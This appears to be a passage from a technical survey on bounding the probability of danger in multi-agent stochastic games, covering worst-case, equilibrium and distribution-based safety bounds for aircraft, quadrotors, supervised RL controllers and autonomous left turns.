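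This budget is safe only if the other driver chooses without seeing the ego agent's current move. Suppose the other driver reacts fast enough to go exactly when the ego agent goes. As long as both wait, an ego agent using p = 0.1 keeps its full budget. It goes at least once in ten rounds with probability about 0.65, and its first Go leads to a crash with probability 0.2. The danger probability is therefore at least 0.13, well over the threshold. Against such a driver, the ego agent has to deduct the charge from its budget in every round, even when both drivers wait.

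### Aircraft and quadrotors

Control engineers study the same game for systems with continuous quantities such as position and speed. In *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues (2011) consider a reach-avoid problem, where a controller has to reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set, and an opponent tries to prevent this. In *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013) give the full proofs and treat safety as a special case, since a system stays safe exactly when the opponent fails to steer it into the unsafe set.

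In both papers, the controller chooses first at each step and the opponent sees its choice. The controller therefore never needs to randomise, and the dynamic programme takes the maximum over the opponent's inputs, then the minimum over the controller's. Ding and colleagues accept that this order of play makes the bound more conservative, as with the car that has to swerve first. They suggest future work on games in which neither side sees the other's move.

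Their main application has two aircraft, each flying at 6 nautical miles per minute. In every 15-second step, each aircraft can fly straight or turn left or right at one degree per second. The controller flies the first aircraft, the opponent flies the second, and the wind is random. Danger means that the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other during the next two and a half minutes.

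The calculation gives the worst-case probability of danger for each of about 715,000 combinations of relative position and heading on a grid. Outside the contour where this probability is 1%, the first aircraft has at least a 99% chance of keeping its distance whatever the second one does. The best policy fits in a lookup table. Under this policy, the first aircraft can fly straight when the second is far away, and turns as the second nears the contour.

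The percentages are numerical approximations. Ding and colleagues don't show that the grid calculation converges to the true values, and leave this to future work. The method also becomes impractical beyond about four continuous dimensions, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For busier airspace, they suggest computing the danger for each pair of aircraft and giving priority to the most dangerous pairs. This doesn't guarantee safety for the whole group, because a turn that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another.

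Kamgarpour and colleagues apply the method to a quadrotor that has one second to position itself above a moving ground vehicle. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 0.4 metres per second squared. From certain starting positions and speeds along one axis, the quadrotor reaches the hover region safely with probability at least 0.8, whatever the vehicle does within that limit.

### Supervising a controller that nobody has verified

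A worst-case bound can also let an untrusted controller run most of the time. In *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) pair such a controller with two components. The safety advisor is a policy computed in advance to be as safe as possible against the opponent. The supervisor checks every input the controller proposes and sends the machine either that input or the safety advisor's.

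To check an input, the supervisor multiplies two probabilities. The first is the lowest probability, over the opponent's possible moves, that the steps so far would have been safe. The second is the lowest probability that the run stays safe from here on if the machine takes the proposed input and the safety advisor takes over at the next step. The supervisor accepts the input if one minus the product is within the limit. Zhong and colleagues prove that the danger probability then stays within the limit against any opponent.

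The first factor is stricter than necessary because it counts the risk from the opponent's worst move at each past step, even if the opponent's actual move was harmless. Suppose each Go carries a 1% risk of a crash if the other driver also goes, and the limit is 5%. The supervisor would allow five Gos and reject the sixth, even if the other driver had waited every time. Counting only the Gos that the other driver matched would be just as safe, and in this case it would leave the full 5% available.

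Zhong and colleagues tested the system on a quadrotor that had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle along each of two axes for one minute. The chance of leaving that range was limited to 1% per axis.

| Test | Controller | Inputs accepted, first axis | Inputs accepted, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | random inputs | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Physical test-bed | trained by reinforcement learning | 2.5% | 8.0% |

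In the simulation, every supervised run was safe and every unsupervised run was unsafe. But the simulated vehicle moved at random because a worst-case strategy is hard to compute. The test therefore doesn't show how close a hostile vehicle could come to the limit. On the test-bed, the safety advisor did nearly all the flying. Zhong and colleagues report that the trained controller performed worse there than in simulation because its training model did not match the physical system, so the low acceptance rate may be due more to a poor controller than to an overly cautious bound.

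*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields for turn-based games with several players. Like the shield of Jansen and colleagues, a TempestPy shield rates each action by its risk if the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards, but it assumes that all the unprotected players work against the agent. The shield allows only actions whose risk is at most δ, or the least risky actions if there are none.

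Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield enforces the threshold whatever the environment does. This holds for each action separately, but the risks can still add up over a run, as they do with single-agent shields that check one action at a time. This problem disappears at δ = 0, the threshold they used in their experiment with a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal without being caught, while an unshielded one kept getting caught throughout training. The tool stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small environments.

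With a zero threshold, one can even compute the whole set of safe policies. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) finds every action that is safe against all opponent behaviour, then looks for the policy with the most reward that uses only those actions. The agents can't see everything, which makes finding a safe policy EXPTIME-complete in general. The method avoids that difficulty by assuming that the agent can fully observe whatever matters for safety, such as its position relative to a pedestrian.

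### Do worst-case bounds leave anything to do?

The main objection to these bounds is that they are too restrictive. Against a driver who always goes, each Go brings an expected gain of 0.8 and a danger probability of 0.2. An ego agent with a budget of 0.05 can therefore gain at most 0.2 in total, however many junctions lie ahead. If real drivers seldom go at the same time, the agent gives up many safe crossings to guard against a driver who always goes, whom it will probably never meet.

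Much of this loss comes from using a fixed policy, and an ego agent can avoid that part by watching the other driver. Suppose the other driver goes one time in ten, but the ego agent doesn't know this. The table shows the ego agent's expected gain over ten rounds, with the danger probability limited to 0.05.

| Ego agent's approach | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Same p every round, safe against any driver | 0.25 |
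| p = 0.25 until the other driver first goes, then always Wait | 1.6 |
| Best possible if it knew the other driver's policy | 2.45 |

The second approach is safe against any driver who can't see the ego agent's current move, and it still earns about two-thirds of the reward that full knowledge would allow. The ego agent takes risks while the other driver behaves well, then switches to its safest policy once its risk budget runs out. The aircraft policy similarly calls for a turn only when the worst case is close.

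A fallback does not help if even the safest policy is too dangerous. In the earlier example where a driver may slide into a waiting car, v is 0.06 for a single crossing, so no policy meets a threshold of 0.05. Over ten crossings, v rises to about 0.46. If an oncoming driver might do anything, they could steer across the centre line at the last moment, so an ego agent that required a small v could hardly ever drive on an ordinary two-way road.

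The usual remedy is to limit what the opponent can do. The vehicle under the quadrotor has a maximum acceleration, and the second aircraft can't turn faster than one degree per second. Physical limits like these remove some of the opponent's actions, so all of the theory still applies. Limits on behaviour, such as a rule that the other driver goes at most half the time, bring larger gains, but they require some reason to believe the opponent will obey them, such as a promise.

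A guarantee of this kind holds only while the other agents stay within the assumed limits. If the ego agent goes half the time because it assumes the other driver does too, but the other driver always goes, the danger probability is 0.1 instead of 0.05. A designer can allow for such violations if there is a reliable limit on how often they happen. If at most 1% of drivers break the rule and the ego agent goes with probability p, the danger probability is at most 0.99 × 0.1p + 0.01 × 0.2p = 0.101p, so reducing p from 0.5 to about 0.495 keeps the danger probability within 0.05.

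## Bounds that hold in equilibrium

An equilibrium bound holds when each agent uses the policy that best serves its own aims, given what the others do. In traffic, for example, most drivers want to reach their destination without crashing. A worst-case bound does not take these aims into account.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. It specifies what every agent does, so each agent has a single danger probability to compare with δ. That probability depends on what the agents want. If both drivers at the crossing care only about getting across, the only equilibrium is for both to always go, and the danger probability is 0.2. If both care only about avoiding a crash, a pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when at least one driver always waits, and the danger probability is 0.

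### When safety is every agent's only aim

Suppose each agent has its own safe set of states, so one agent's danger state may be harmless to another. An agent gets 1 if the run stays in its safe set forever and 0 otherwise. Secchi and Sudderth (2002) proved in *Stay-in-a-set games* that every such game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium, for any number of agents. They also proved that if the set of states is countably infinite, the game has an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy.

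In these games, an agent's danger probability in equilibrium is never higher than its worst-case value v. If it were, the agent could gain by switching to the policy that guarantees v. The equilibrium probability can be much lower than v. In the earlier example where a driver who goes may slide into a car that waits, v is 0.06. But if both drivers only want to avoid a crash, each does best to wait whatever the other does, and the danger probability is 0.

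Hansen and Raskin (2019) describe Secchi and Sudderth's equilibrium policies in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* and outline the proof in the slides of a talk. The proof is by induction on the number of agents that are still safe. If only one is left, the others can no longer affect their own payoffs, so the proof can give them any memoryless deterministic policies. The last agent then faces an MDP, which has an optimal policy.

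The induction step assumes the theorem holds for games with fewer than n safe agents and proves it for games with n. Once an agent enters danger, the rest of the run is a game with fewer safe agents, which has an equilibrium by assumption. The proof replaces the rest of the run with the payoffs from that equilibrium, so only the stage before the first agent enters danger remains to be solved. For this stage, the proof uses a uniform bound on the time until an agent enters danger or none can.

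In the resulting equilibrium, each agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state and on which agents have already lost. With n agents, recording who has lost takes n bits of shared memory.

### A game with no memoryless equilibrium

Secchi and Sudderth asked whether the agents need even this much memory. Hansen and Raskin showed that they sometimes do. In their game, two agents take turns, and each can try to quit or continue.

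| Choice | Both safe for good | Both in danger | Other agent's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 quits | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 1 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 quits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whenever agent 2 continues, it also has a 1/4 chance of entering a danger state of its own. Play goes on after that, because agent 1 is still safe. If nobody ever quits, agent 1 stays safe and agent 2 is certain to lose.

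Suppose an equilibrium in memoryless policies exists. If agent 2 never quits, agent 1's best reply is also never to quit, since that keeps agent 1 perfectly safe. But then agent 2 is certain to lose and would do better to quit.

If agent 2 quits with any positive probability, play is certain to end. Agent 1 then wants to be the one who ends it, because both agents are safe with probability 2/3 when agent 1 quits successfully and only 1/3 when agent 2 does. So agent 1 always quits. Agent 2 then does better to continue. By its next turn, either choice gives it a 6/16 chance of permanent safety, but quitting gives it a 9/16 chance of danger and continuing only 7/16. Agent 2 therefore never quits, which contradicts the assumption.

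Memory solves the problem because agent 2 has no preferences left once it has lost, so its later behaviour can be whatever the equilibrium needs. Hansen and Raskin give two equilibria of this kind:

| Before agent 2 loses on its own | Afterwards | Agent 1's danger | Agent 2's danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 quits with probability 4/7, agent 2 with probability 1/4 | Neither ever quits | 0.333 | 0.500 |
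| Agent 1 always quits, agent 2 never does | Both always quit | 0.338 | 0.385 |

With a threshold of 0.4, agent 2 is safe in one equilibrium and not in the other. An equilibrium bound is therefore ambiguous even when every agent's only objective is safety. Both equilibria also depend on what agent 2 does once it is indifferent between its actions.

The example depends on an unlimited horizon. With a fixed horizon, working backward from the last step gives an equilibrium in which agents need to know only the current state and the number of steps left. The game also has memoryless ε-equilibria for every ε above zero. For instance, agent 1 can always quit while agent 2 quits with probability ε.

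### When all agents share one objective

In *Markov Potential Game with Final-Time Reach-Avoid Objectives*, Li and Vinod (2024) give every agent the same aim. They apply this to air traffic, where each aircraft has to reach its own target by a set time. All the agents maximise the probability that everyone arrives and no two aircraft are ever in the same place. If one aircraft fails, they all get nothing, so no aircraft prefers a route that endangers two others.

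Li and Vinod assume that each aircraft moves independently of the others and chooses its actions based on its own position and the time. Because all the aircraft have the same objective, the model is a potential game, and such games always have an equilibrium in deterministic policies. The aircraft can find one by taking turns updating their policies. Each calculates how likely the others are to be in each place at each time, then uses dynamic programming to find its own best policy. Every change that helps one aircraft raises the shared objective, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end.

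The agents may end at a poor equilibrium. Suppose two aircraft have to use different corridors. They succeed with probability 0.99 if aircraft A goes north and B goes south, but only with probability 0.90 if A goes south and B goes north. If they start with the worse assignment, neither will switch alone, because they would then share a corridor and collide. With a failure limit of 0.05, they are stuck at an equilibrium with twice the allowed risk, although a much safer one exists.

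Li and Vinod acknowledge that an equilibrium gives only a lower bound on the best achievable success probability. A policy that used every aircraft's position could do better, but the memory it needs would grow exponentially with the number of aircraft, and the aircraft would all have to share their positions at every step.

### Maximising reward within a limit

Most agents have goals besides safety, so a more realistic model has each agent maximise its reward subject to a limit on danger. In a constrained equilibrium, every agent meets its own limit, and no agent can earn more reward by switching to another policy that meets its limit.

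Whether an agent meets its safety limit can depend on the other agents' policies, and this can prevent an equilibrium. Suppose two drivers each decide how often to use their headlights at night. Using the lights costs a little money, and each driver is safe enough only if the *other* driver's lights are on at least half the time. Whenever both limits hold, either driver can save money by switching off without affecting their own danger, so no constrained equilibrium exists. Jordan and Kamgarpour use a game of this form to show that separate limits can rule out an equilibrium even when every reward and constraint is linear.

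A shared constraint removes the problem by requiring each agent to respect everyone's limits. Neither driver may switch off their lights if that endangers the other, and both using their lights half the time is an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which each agent's choices restrict what the others may choose is called a generalised Nash equilibrium.

At the crossing, a collision is a danger state for both drivers, so they share the constraint pq ≤ 0.25 if they have the same threshold. If their thresholds differ, the more cautious driver gives way. Suppose the ego agent allows a danger probability of 0.05 and the other driver allows 0.051. The ego agent needs pq ≤ 0.25, but the other driver keeps raising q until pq reaches 0.255 or q reaches 1. The only equilibrium is p = 0.25 and q = 1. The 0.001 difference in their thresholds leaves the ego agent with a gain of 0.2 and the other driver with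 0.95.

### When a constrained equilibrium exists

Existence theorems usually require each agent to have a strictly feasible policy, whatever the others do. In the present setting, this means a policy with a danger probability below δ, not just equal to it. Researchers call this a Slater condition, and it comes in several strengths:

- Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, let the strictly feasible policy depend on what the others do.
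- *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) also has a version in which the margin can't shrink to zero as the others' policies vary.
- Altman and Shwartz require a single policy that is strictly feasible against everything the others might do, according to *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012). The 2012 paper adds that an agent doesn't need this condition if its constraints are linear and don't depend on the others.

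With two agents, a fixed horizon and one danger constraint, all three versions are equivalent to v < δ by the minimax theorem. The theorems then apply only where the ego agent already has a policy that is safe against a hostile opponent. In equilibrium, the ego agent can also take more risk when the other agent is not hostile.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails in the sliding-cars example, where v is 0.06 and δ is 0.05, but the game still has an equilibrium in which one driver goes five times in six and the other never goes. The danger probability is then exactly 0.05, and neither driver can go more often.

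The strict inequality matters because existence proofs need each agent's options to change smoothly as the others change their policies. Jordan and Kamgarpour illustrate the problem with the constraint (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) ≥ 0. Agent 2 has to keep x₂ at or below ½ when x₁ is below ½, and at or above ½ when x₁ is above ½. A small change in x₁ can therefore make agent 2's best choice jump from one end of its range to the other.

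For finite games, Altman and Shwartz use occupancy measures to prove that an equilibrium exists. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) explains that, once the other agents' policies are given, each agent's best response solves a linear programme. Occupancy measures that are all best responses to one another form an equilibrium. The 2021 paper extends the approach to general state spaces for discounted rewards and constraints, though discounting gives too little weight to late danger.

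The 2023 paper covers undiscounted totals, so it can handle the danger probability itself by counting 1 for the first entry into danger. It requires the game to be absorbing, meaning that whatever the agents do, play reaches a region where nothing more is added to the totals, and the expected time to get there is finite. Under this assumption, the Slater condition and some technical conditions, there is an equilibrium in memoryless policies, and no agent can improve on its own policy even by using the whole history. The repeated crossing game with a 10% chance of stopping after each round is absorbing, but Hansen and Raskin's game is not, since it goes on forever if neither agent ever quits.

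Jordan and Kamgarpour prove existence for shared constraints in one-shot games without requiring strict feasibility against every behaviour. Debreu's 1952 theorem assumes that each agent always has a feasible response, and Rosen's 1965 theorem assumes that the set of feasible joint policies is convex. The crossing game meets Debreu's assumption but not Rosen's. Jordan and Kamgarpour need neither assumption, but they do assume that rewards and constraints are concave in each agent's own policy, and that whenever a joint policy reaches the limit of one or more constraints, each agent can change its own policy in a direction that loosens all of them. At the crossing, either driver can do this by going less often.

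Their proof has the agents choose best responses one after another, because simultaneous best responses could leave the feasible region. The paper leaves Markov games to future work. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) reports that even the simpler, deterministic games in its title have no general existence theory.

### Shared limits on the probability of a violation

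In *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints*, Yadollahi, Kebriaei and Soudjani (2025) study agents who share a limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule. The state changes linearly with everyone's actions, plus random noise. Each agent commits to its whole sequence of actions at the start, so it can't react to the others' actions or to the noise.

Even this restricted problem is NP-hard in general, because the probability constraint isn't convex. Yadollahi and colleagues replace that constraint with a stricter one, which requires the average outcome to be far enough inside the safe region that the probability of a violation is below the limit. This guarantee assumes that the noise has a property called concentration of measure, which limits how often any reasonably smooth function of the noise is far from its mean.

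The safety margin can be larger than necessary. If the clearance between two vehicles varies around its average with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 metre, an average clearance of about 1.64 metres keeps the chance of contact at 5%. A standard concentration inequality, which doesn't use the exact shape of the distribution, requires about 2.72 metres.

With convex costs and a strictly feasible joint plan, the stricter game has an equilibrium. This is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The safety limit still holds exactly, since every plan that meets the stricter constraint also meets the original one. The size of ε depends on how much the two constraints differ and how much the agents would gain from relaxing the stricter one. Yadollahi and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds an equilibrium from samples of the noise,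 without knowing its distribution, and prove that it converges if the agents' incentives satisfy a monotonicity condition.

### Which equilibrium at the crossing?

In the crossing game with the shared constraint pq ≤ 0.25, each driver gains more by going more often. The ego agent therefore chooses the largest p the constraint allows, which is 0.25/q, or 1 if q is below 0.25. The other driver chooses q in the same way. The equilibria are exactly the pairs with pq = 0.25, from (0.25, 1) to (1, 0.25).

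All of these have a danger probability of 0.05, but they divide the gains differently. At (1, 0.25), the ego agent gains 0.95 and the other driver gains 0.2. At (0.25, 1), these gains are reversed. At (0.5, 0.5), each gains 0.45. The equal split is the fairest, but it is less efficient, with a total gain of 0.9 compared with 1.15 at either extreme.

Suppose each driver knows all this and plays its part in one of these three equilibria, without knowing which one the other has chosen. The table gives the danger probability.

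| Ego agent | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

If each driver plays its favourite, the result is (1, 1), and the danger probability is four times the threshold. If each picks one of the three at random, the danger probability averages about 0.068, still above the threshold. Over ten crossings with the same p and q in every round, the constraint tightens to pq ≤ 0.0256, but each driver's favourite is still to go every time. If both do so, the probability of a crash over the ten crossings is 0.89.

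Extra conditions can reduce the number of equilibria. Yadollahi and colleagues look for one in which all agents face the same penalty for using up the shared constraint. At the crossing, a common penalty per unit of pq reduces a whole curve of equilibria to three: (0.5, 0.5) and the two extremes, which the drivers disagree about most. The drivers still need something outside the game, such as a promise or a traffic light, to choose among them.

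### Can an algorithm tell whether a safe equilibrium exists?

A designer might at least want to know whether a game has any equilibrium that meets the required safety level. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, proved that no algorithm can answer this for every game. They studied turn-based games in which each player either wins or loses each run, and showed that it is undecidable whether there is an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1.

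The proof uses two-counter machines, which store two whole numbers and can carry out any computation. No algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine halts. Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a game, so an algorithm that answered the question about equilibria would also determine whether the machine halts.

Henzinger and Thejaswini point out in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) that the undecidability proof works with ten players and uses games that are certain to end. In such a game, a player wins with probability 1 exactly when its probability of ending in a losing state is 0. If losing states count as danger states, the question is therefore undecidable even for δ = 0.

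This is consistent with Secchi and Sudderth's theorem, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is safe. Ummels and Wojtczak mention an earlier algorithm that always computes an equilibrium, but it may return one in which every player is certain to lose, even when they all win in another.

The difficulty comes from policies with unlimited memory in games of unlimited length. Ummels and Wojtczak give a game in which one player can win with probability 1 in equilibrium only if the policies use infinite memory. The table shows their results for each version of the question.

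| Equilibria allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any | Undecidable |
| Deterministic policies only | Undecidable |
| Finite memory only | Undecidable |
| Memoryless policies only | NP-hard, typically in PSPACE |
| Memoryless deterministic policies only | Typically NP-complete |
| Every player wins or loses with probability 1, as specified | Decidable, in many cases in polynomial time |

Memoryless policies help because they consist of finitely many numbers, one probability for each state and action. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) expresses the requirements as a single statement that some real numbers satisfy certain equations and inequalities. An algorithm can check any such statement using polynomial memory. The same idea works for a fixed horizon, where there are finitely many histories, although their number grows exponentially with the horizon.

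The last row of the table covers a designer who requires zero risk for every agent. The question becomes undecidable if the designer requires zero risk for only one agent and puts no constraint on the others' outcomes.

Henzinger and Thejaswini allow players unlimited memory but accept an approximate answer. For games that are certain to end, their algorithm runs in exponential time. A yes output means that there is an ε-equilibrium whose payoffs are within ε of the required ranges, and a no output means that no exact equilibrium has payoffs within those ranges.

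The algorithm works because the game will probably end within a fixed number of steps, so what the agents do afterwards has little effect on anyone's payoff. They can follow an equilibrium for those steps and then switch to memoryless policies. Testing whether a joint policy is an ε-equilibrium requires only each player's expected payoff and the most that player could get by deviating. The algorithm covers the possible combinations of these values with a grid and works backward through the steps.

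The number of steps can be very large. For a game with 10 non-final states, transition probabilities of at least 0.5, payoffs between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 68,000 steps. With 20 non-final states, it gives about 140 million.

Another approach is to change what the agents want. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a thesis by Léonard Brice, considers extreme pessimists, who judge a joint policy by the worst payoff they could get with positive probability, and extreme optimists, who judge it by the best. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete if every player is one or the other, and takes polynomial time if all are optimists. Brice (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, describes this as the first decidable case for such games with no limit on the number of players or the kinds of policy. Henzinger and Thejaswini extend the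 NP-completeness result to games with simultaneous moves.

Pessimists are a natural model for systems that can't tolerate any risk. Brice's example is a bank server and an online shop facing a hacker who may break into one of them but never both. Each system plans as if it will be the victim. This model makes the problem decidable by dropping probability thresholds. A pessimist treats a danger probability of 0.0001 exactly like one of 0.9, so the model can't represent an agent that accepts a risk of up to 5%.

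### When the others don't play their part

The main weakness of an equilibrium bound is that it holds only while the other agents follow their equilibrium policies. In equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone, but the definition doesn't limit how much a deviation could harm the others.

In a constrained equilibrium, even the claim that no agent can gain by deviating depends on the agents respecting the constraint. At (0.5, 0.5), the other driver could double its gain from 0.45 to 0.9 by always going, which would raise the danger probability to 0.1. The driver stays at 0.5 only because it has accepted the limit. If its threshold is looser than the ego agent assumes, or if it has none, the ego agent's calculation is wrong.

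Rare accidental mistakes are easier to handle. Suppose the drivers settle on (1, 0.25), but each does the opposite of what it intended 2% of the time. The ego agent then goes with probability 0.98 and the other driver with probability 0.26, so the danger probability is about 0.051. A slightly stricter limit would offset the increase. A small margin cannot protect the ego agent if the other driver has a different equilibrium in mind, because q could then be anything from 0.25 to 1.

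The more often the ego agent goes, the more an error in q changes the danger probability. An error of 0.1 changes it by 0.02 if the ego agent always goes, but by only 0.005 if it goes a quarter of the time. The equilibrium at (0.25, 1) is the only one that keeps the ego agent within its threshold whatever the other driver does. The ego agent also gains least in this equilibrium, and it goes only as often as the worst-case bound already allows.

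## Predicting the other agents from a fixed distribution

Worst-case bounds guard against behaviour that few drivers ever show, and equilibrium bounds fail when the other agents follow a different equilibrium. A designer can instead observe how other agents usually behave, describe that behaviour with a probability distribution, and keep the ego agent's danger probability below δ under that distribution. Isele and colleagues did this for the left turn in Mountain View. Their method is early and fairly crude, but it uses a measured prediction error to calculate a number that one can compare with δ, so its assumptions are easy to test.

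### One action per agent

An action that looks harmless now may make a crash unavoidable three seconds later, so a safety check has to cover future steps. The most direct check enumerates every sequence of joint actions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Isele and colleagues estimate that a car needs about five seconds to enter a junction from a standstill, which is 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. Two cars with four actions each have 16 joint actions per step, so there are 16²⁵, or about 10³⁰, sequences to check.

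The backward calculation avoids listing sequences, but it needs a value for every joint state, and each extra car multiplies the number of states. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) used a coarse grid with 204 states for the ego car, 793 for another car and 145 for a pedestrian, which gives about 23 million joint states.

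Isele and colleagues reduce the computation by assuming that each agent picks one high-level action, such as turning left or driving straight on, and keeps to it until the horizon. They then check each combination of high-level actions once per step. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they simplify further by predicting a single path for each agent, either its most probable path or the one it would follow at constant velocity.

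The table shows the effect for 25 steps if each agent has four actions per step or three high-level actions.

| What the check covers | Two agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of joint actions | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Every combination of high-level actions, at each step | 225 | 18,225 |
| One predicted path per agent, at each step | 50 | 150 |

In exchange, the model assumes that every agent keeps the same high-level action for five seconds. To allow for smaller reactions, Isele and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the predicted position at every step, so each prediction has a mean and a variance. The variance covers different ways of carrying out the same action, such as braking a little earlier or later. They acknowledge that this ignores many cases that an adversary could create.

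### Masking unsafe actions

Action masking removes some of a learner's actions before it chooses one. In Isele and colleagues' pipeline, the car's sensor data goes to a neural network, which learns when to go, and to a prediction module, which determines which actions the network can choose. The network has four possible actions: waiting, or going while accelerating at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared.

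For each acceleration, the prediction module steps forward in time until the ego car has finished its turn. At every step, it compares the region where the ego car might be with the region where each traffic car might be. If the ego car's region overlaps a traffic car's region at any step, the module masks that acceleration. The network then chooses from the remaining accelerations. If all three are masked, the car waits.

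The regions grow as the module predicts further ahead. Each traffic car starts with 2 metres of uncertainty for detection errors, and the module adds an allowance that grows quadratically with time. Quadratic growth suits a constant-velocity prediction, which ignores acceleration. For example, a driver who accelerates steadily at 1.2 metres per second squared is 0.6 metres ahead of the prediction after one second and 15 metres ahead after five.

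The same mask applies during training and afterwards, so the network can learn by ordinary trial and error among the permitted actions. Once the car goes, it keeps the chosen acceleration until it reaches its target speed. Each run contains at most one risky decision, so the risks of separately approved actions can't add up as they do with shields that check one action at a time.

A mask can also use worst-case predictions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that computes everywhere the surrounding vehicles could be and removes any lane change that crosses those areas. If no safe action remains, the car falls back on adaptive cruise control. Such a mask needs no distribution, but it also removes lane changes through places where other cars will almost never be.

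### Deriving the bound

The mask keeps the agent out of danger as long as every traffic car stays inside its predicted region, so the danger probability is at most the probability that some car leaves its region. Isele and colleagues bound this probability with Chebyshev's inequality. If a quantity has standard deviation σ, the probability that it differs from its mean by at least kσ is at most 1/k².

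The average squared deviation is σ². If a share r of outcomes deviates by at least kσ, those outcomes contribute at least r × k²σ² to that average, so r can't exceed 1/k². This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, which matters because Isele and colleagues define a trajectory's deviation as its largest deviation at any step, and the largest of several Gaussian errors is not itself Gaussian.

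A traffic car that is further away than predicted poses no threat, so only errors in one direction count. The paper therefore halves the bound to 1/(2k²). With a margin of k = 3 standard deviations, the bound is 0.056 for each car, already above a threshold of 0.05.

To get a lower figure, they assume that drivers try to avoid crashes. They split the deviation into a part that the driver controls and a part that is random noise. The symbols are:

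- σ_M, the measured standard deviation of the trajectory;
- σ_c and σ_n, the standard deviations due to control and noise, with σ_M² = σ_c² + σ_n²;
- α_c = σ_c/σ_M and α_n = σ_n/σ_M, so that α_c² + α_n² = 1;
- k, the safety margin in units of σ_M;
- κ_c, the distance that the driver moves away from the collision, in units of σ_c;
- κ, the distance that noise must carry the car before it leaves the margin, in units of σ_n;
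- m, the number of other cars.

If the driver moves away from the collision by κ_cσ_c, noise has to undo that movement and then cross the whole margin of kσ_M. Dividing the total distance by σ_n gives

κ = (k + κ_cα_c)/α_n.

Chebyshev's inequality, halved, then limits the probability for one car to 1/(2κ²). By the union bound, the limit for m cars is m times as large, so the requirement is

m/(2κ²) < δ.

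In Isele and colleagues' example, the standard deviations are 5 metres in total, 4 for control and 3 for noise. The margin is three total standard deviations, or 15 metres, and the driver moves away by two control standard deviations, or 8 metres. Noise therefore has to cover 23 metres, so κ is 23/3, or about 7.7. The bound is about 0.0085 for one car and 0.043 for five, which meets a threshold of 0.05. With a sixth car, the bound would be 0.051, which is above the threshold.

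Without the assumption about evasive drivers, five cars would need a margin of about 35 metres to meet the same threshold. The bound is cautious in one respect, because it counts a crash whenever a car leaves its region and ignores anything the ego car might do to avoid one.

### How much each premise matters

The table changes one premise of the example at a time and keeps the margin at 15 metres.

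| Premise | κ | Bound for one car | Bound for five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.7 | 0.0085 | 0.043 |
| Errors need not be symmetric | 7.7 | 0.017 | 0.084 |
| Control accounts for 3 m and noise for 4 m | 5.3 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| Drivers do not react | 5.0 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Drivers move 8 m towards the collision | 2.3 | 0.092 | 0.46 |

Halving the bound requires large errors to be equally likely in both directions. Without this symmetry, the best one-sided bound is 1/(1 + κ²), about twice the halved bound. For example, the probability reaches this bound if one driver in 60 ends up 23 metres nearer than predicted and the other 59 end up 0.4 metres further away. Real traffic could look a little like this if most drivers hold their speed and a few accelerate hard.

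The split between control and noise is also hard to check. A designer can measure the total spread of 5 metres from recorded trajectories, but can't tell from them which deviations were deliberate. Swapping the control and noise standard deviations doubles the bound, even if drivers still move away by two control standard deviations.

The direction in which drivers react matters most. Isele and colleagues add the control term because the driving literature assumes that drivers want to protect themselves. But a driver might speed up to close the gap, or swerve towards the ego car to avoid a cyclist. If a driver moves 8 metres the wrong way, noise has to cover only 7 metres, and the bound is over ten times as high. For five cars to meet the threshold of 0.05, at most about 1.8% of drivers can behave like this.

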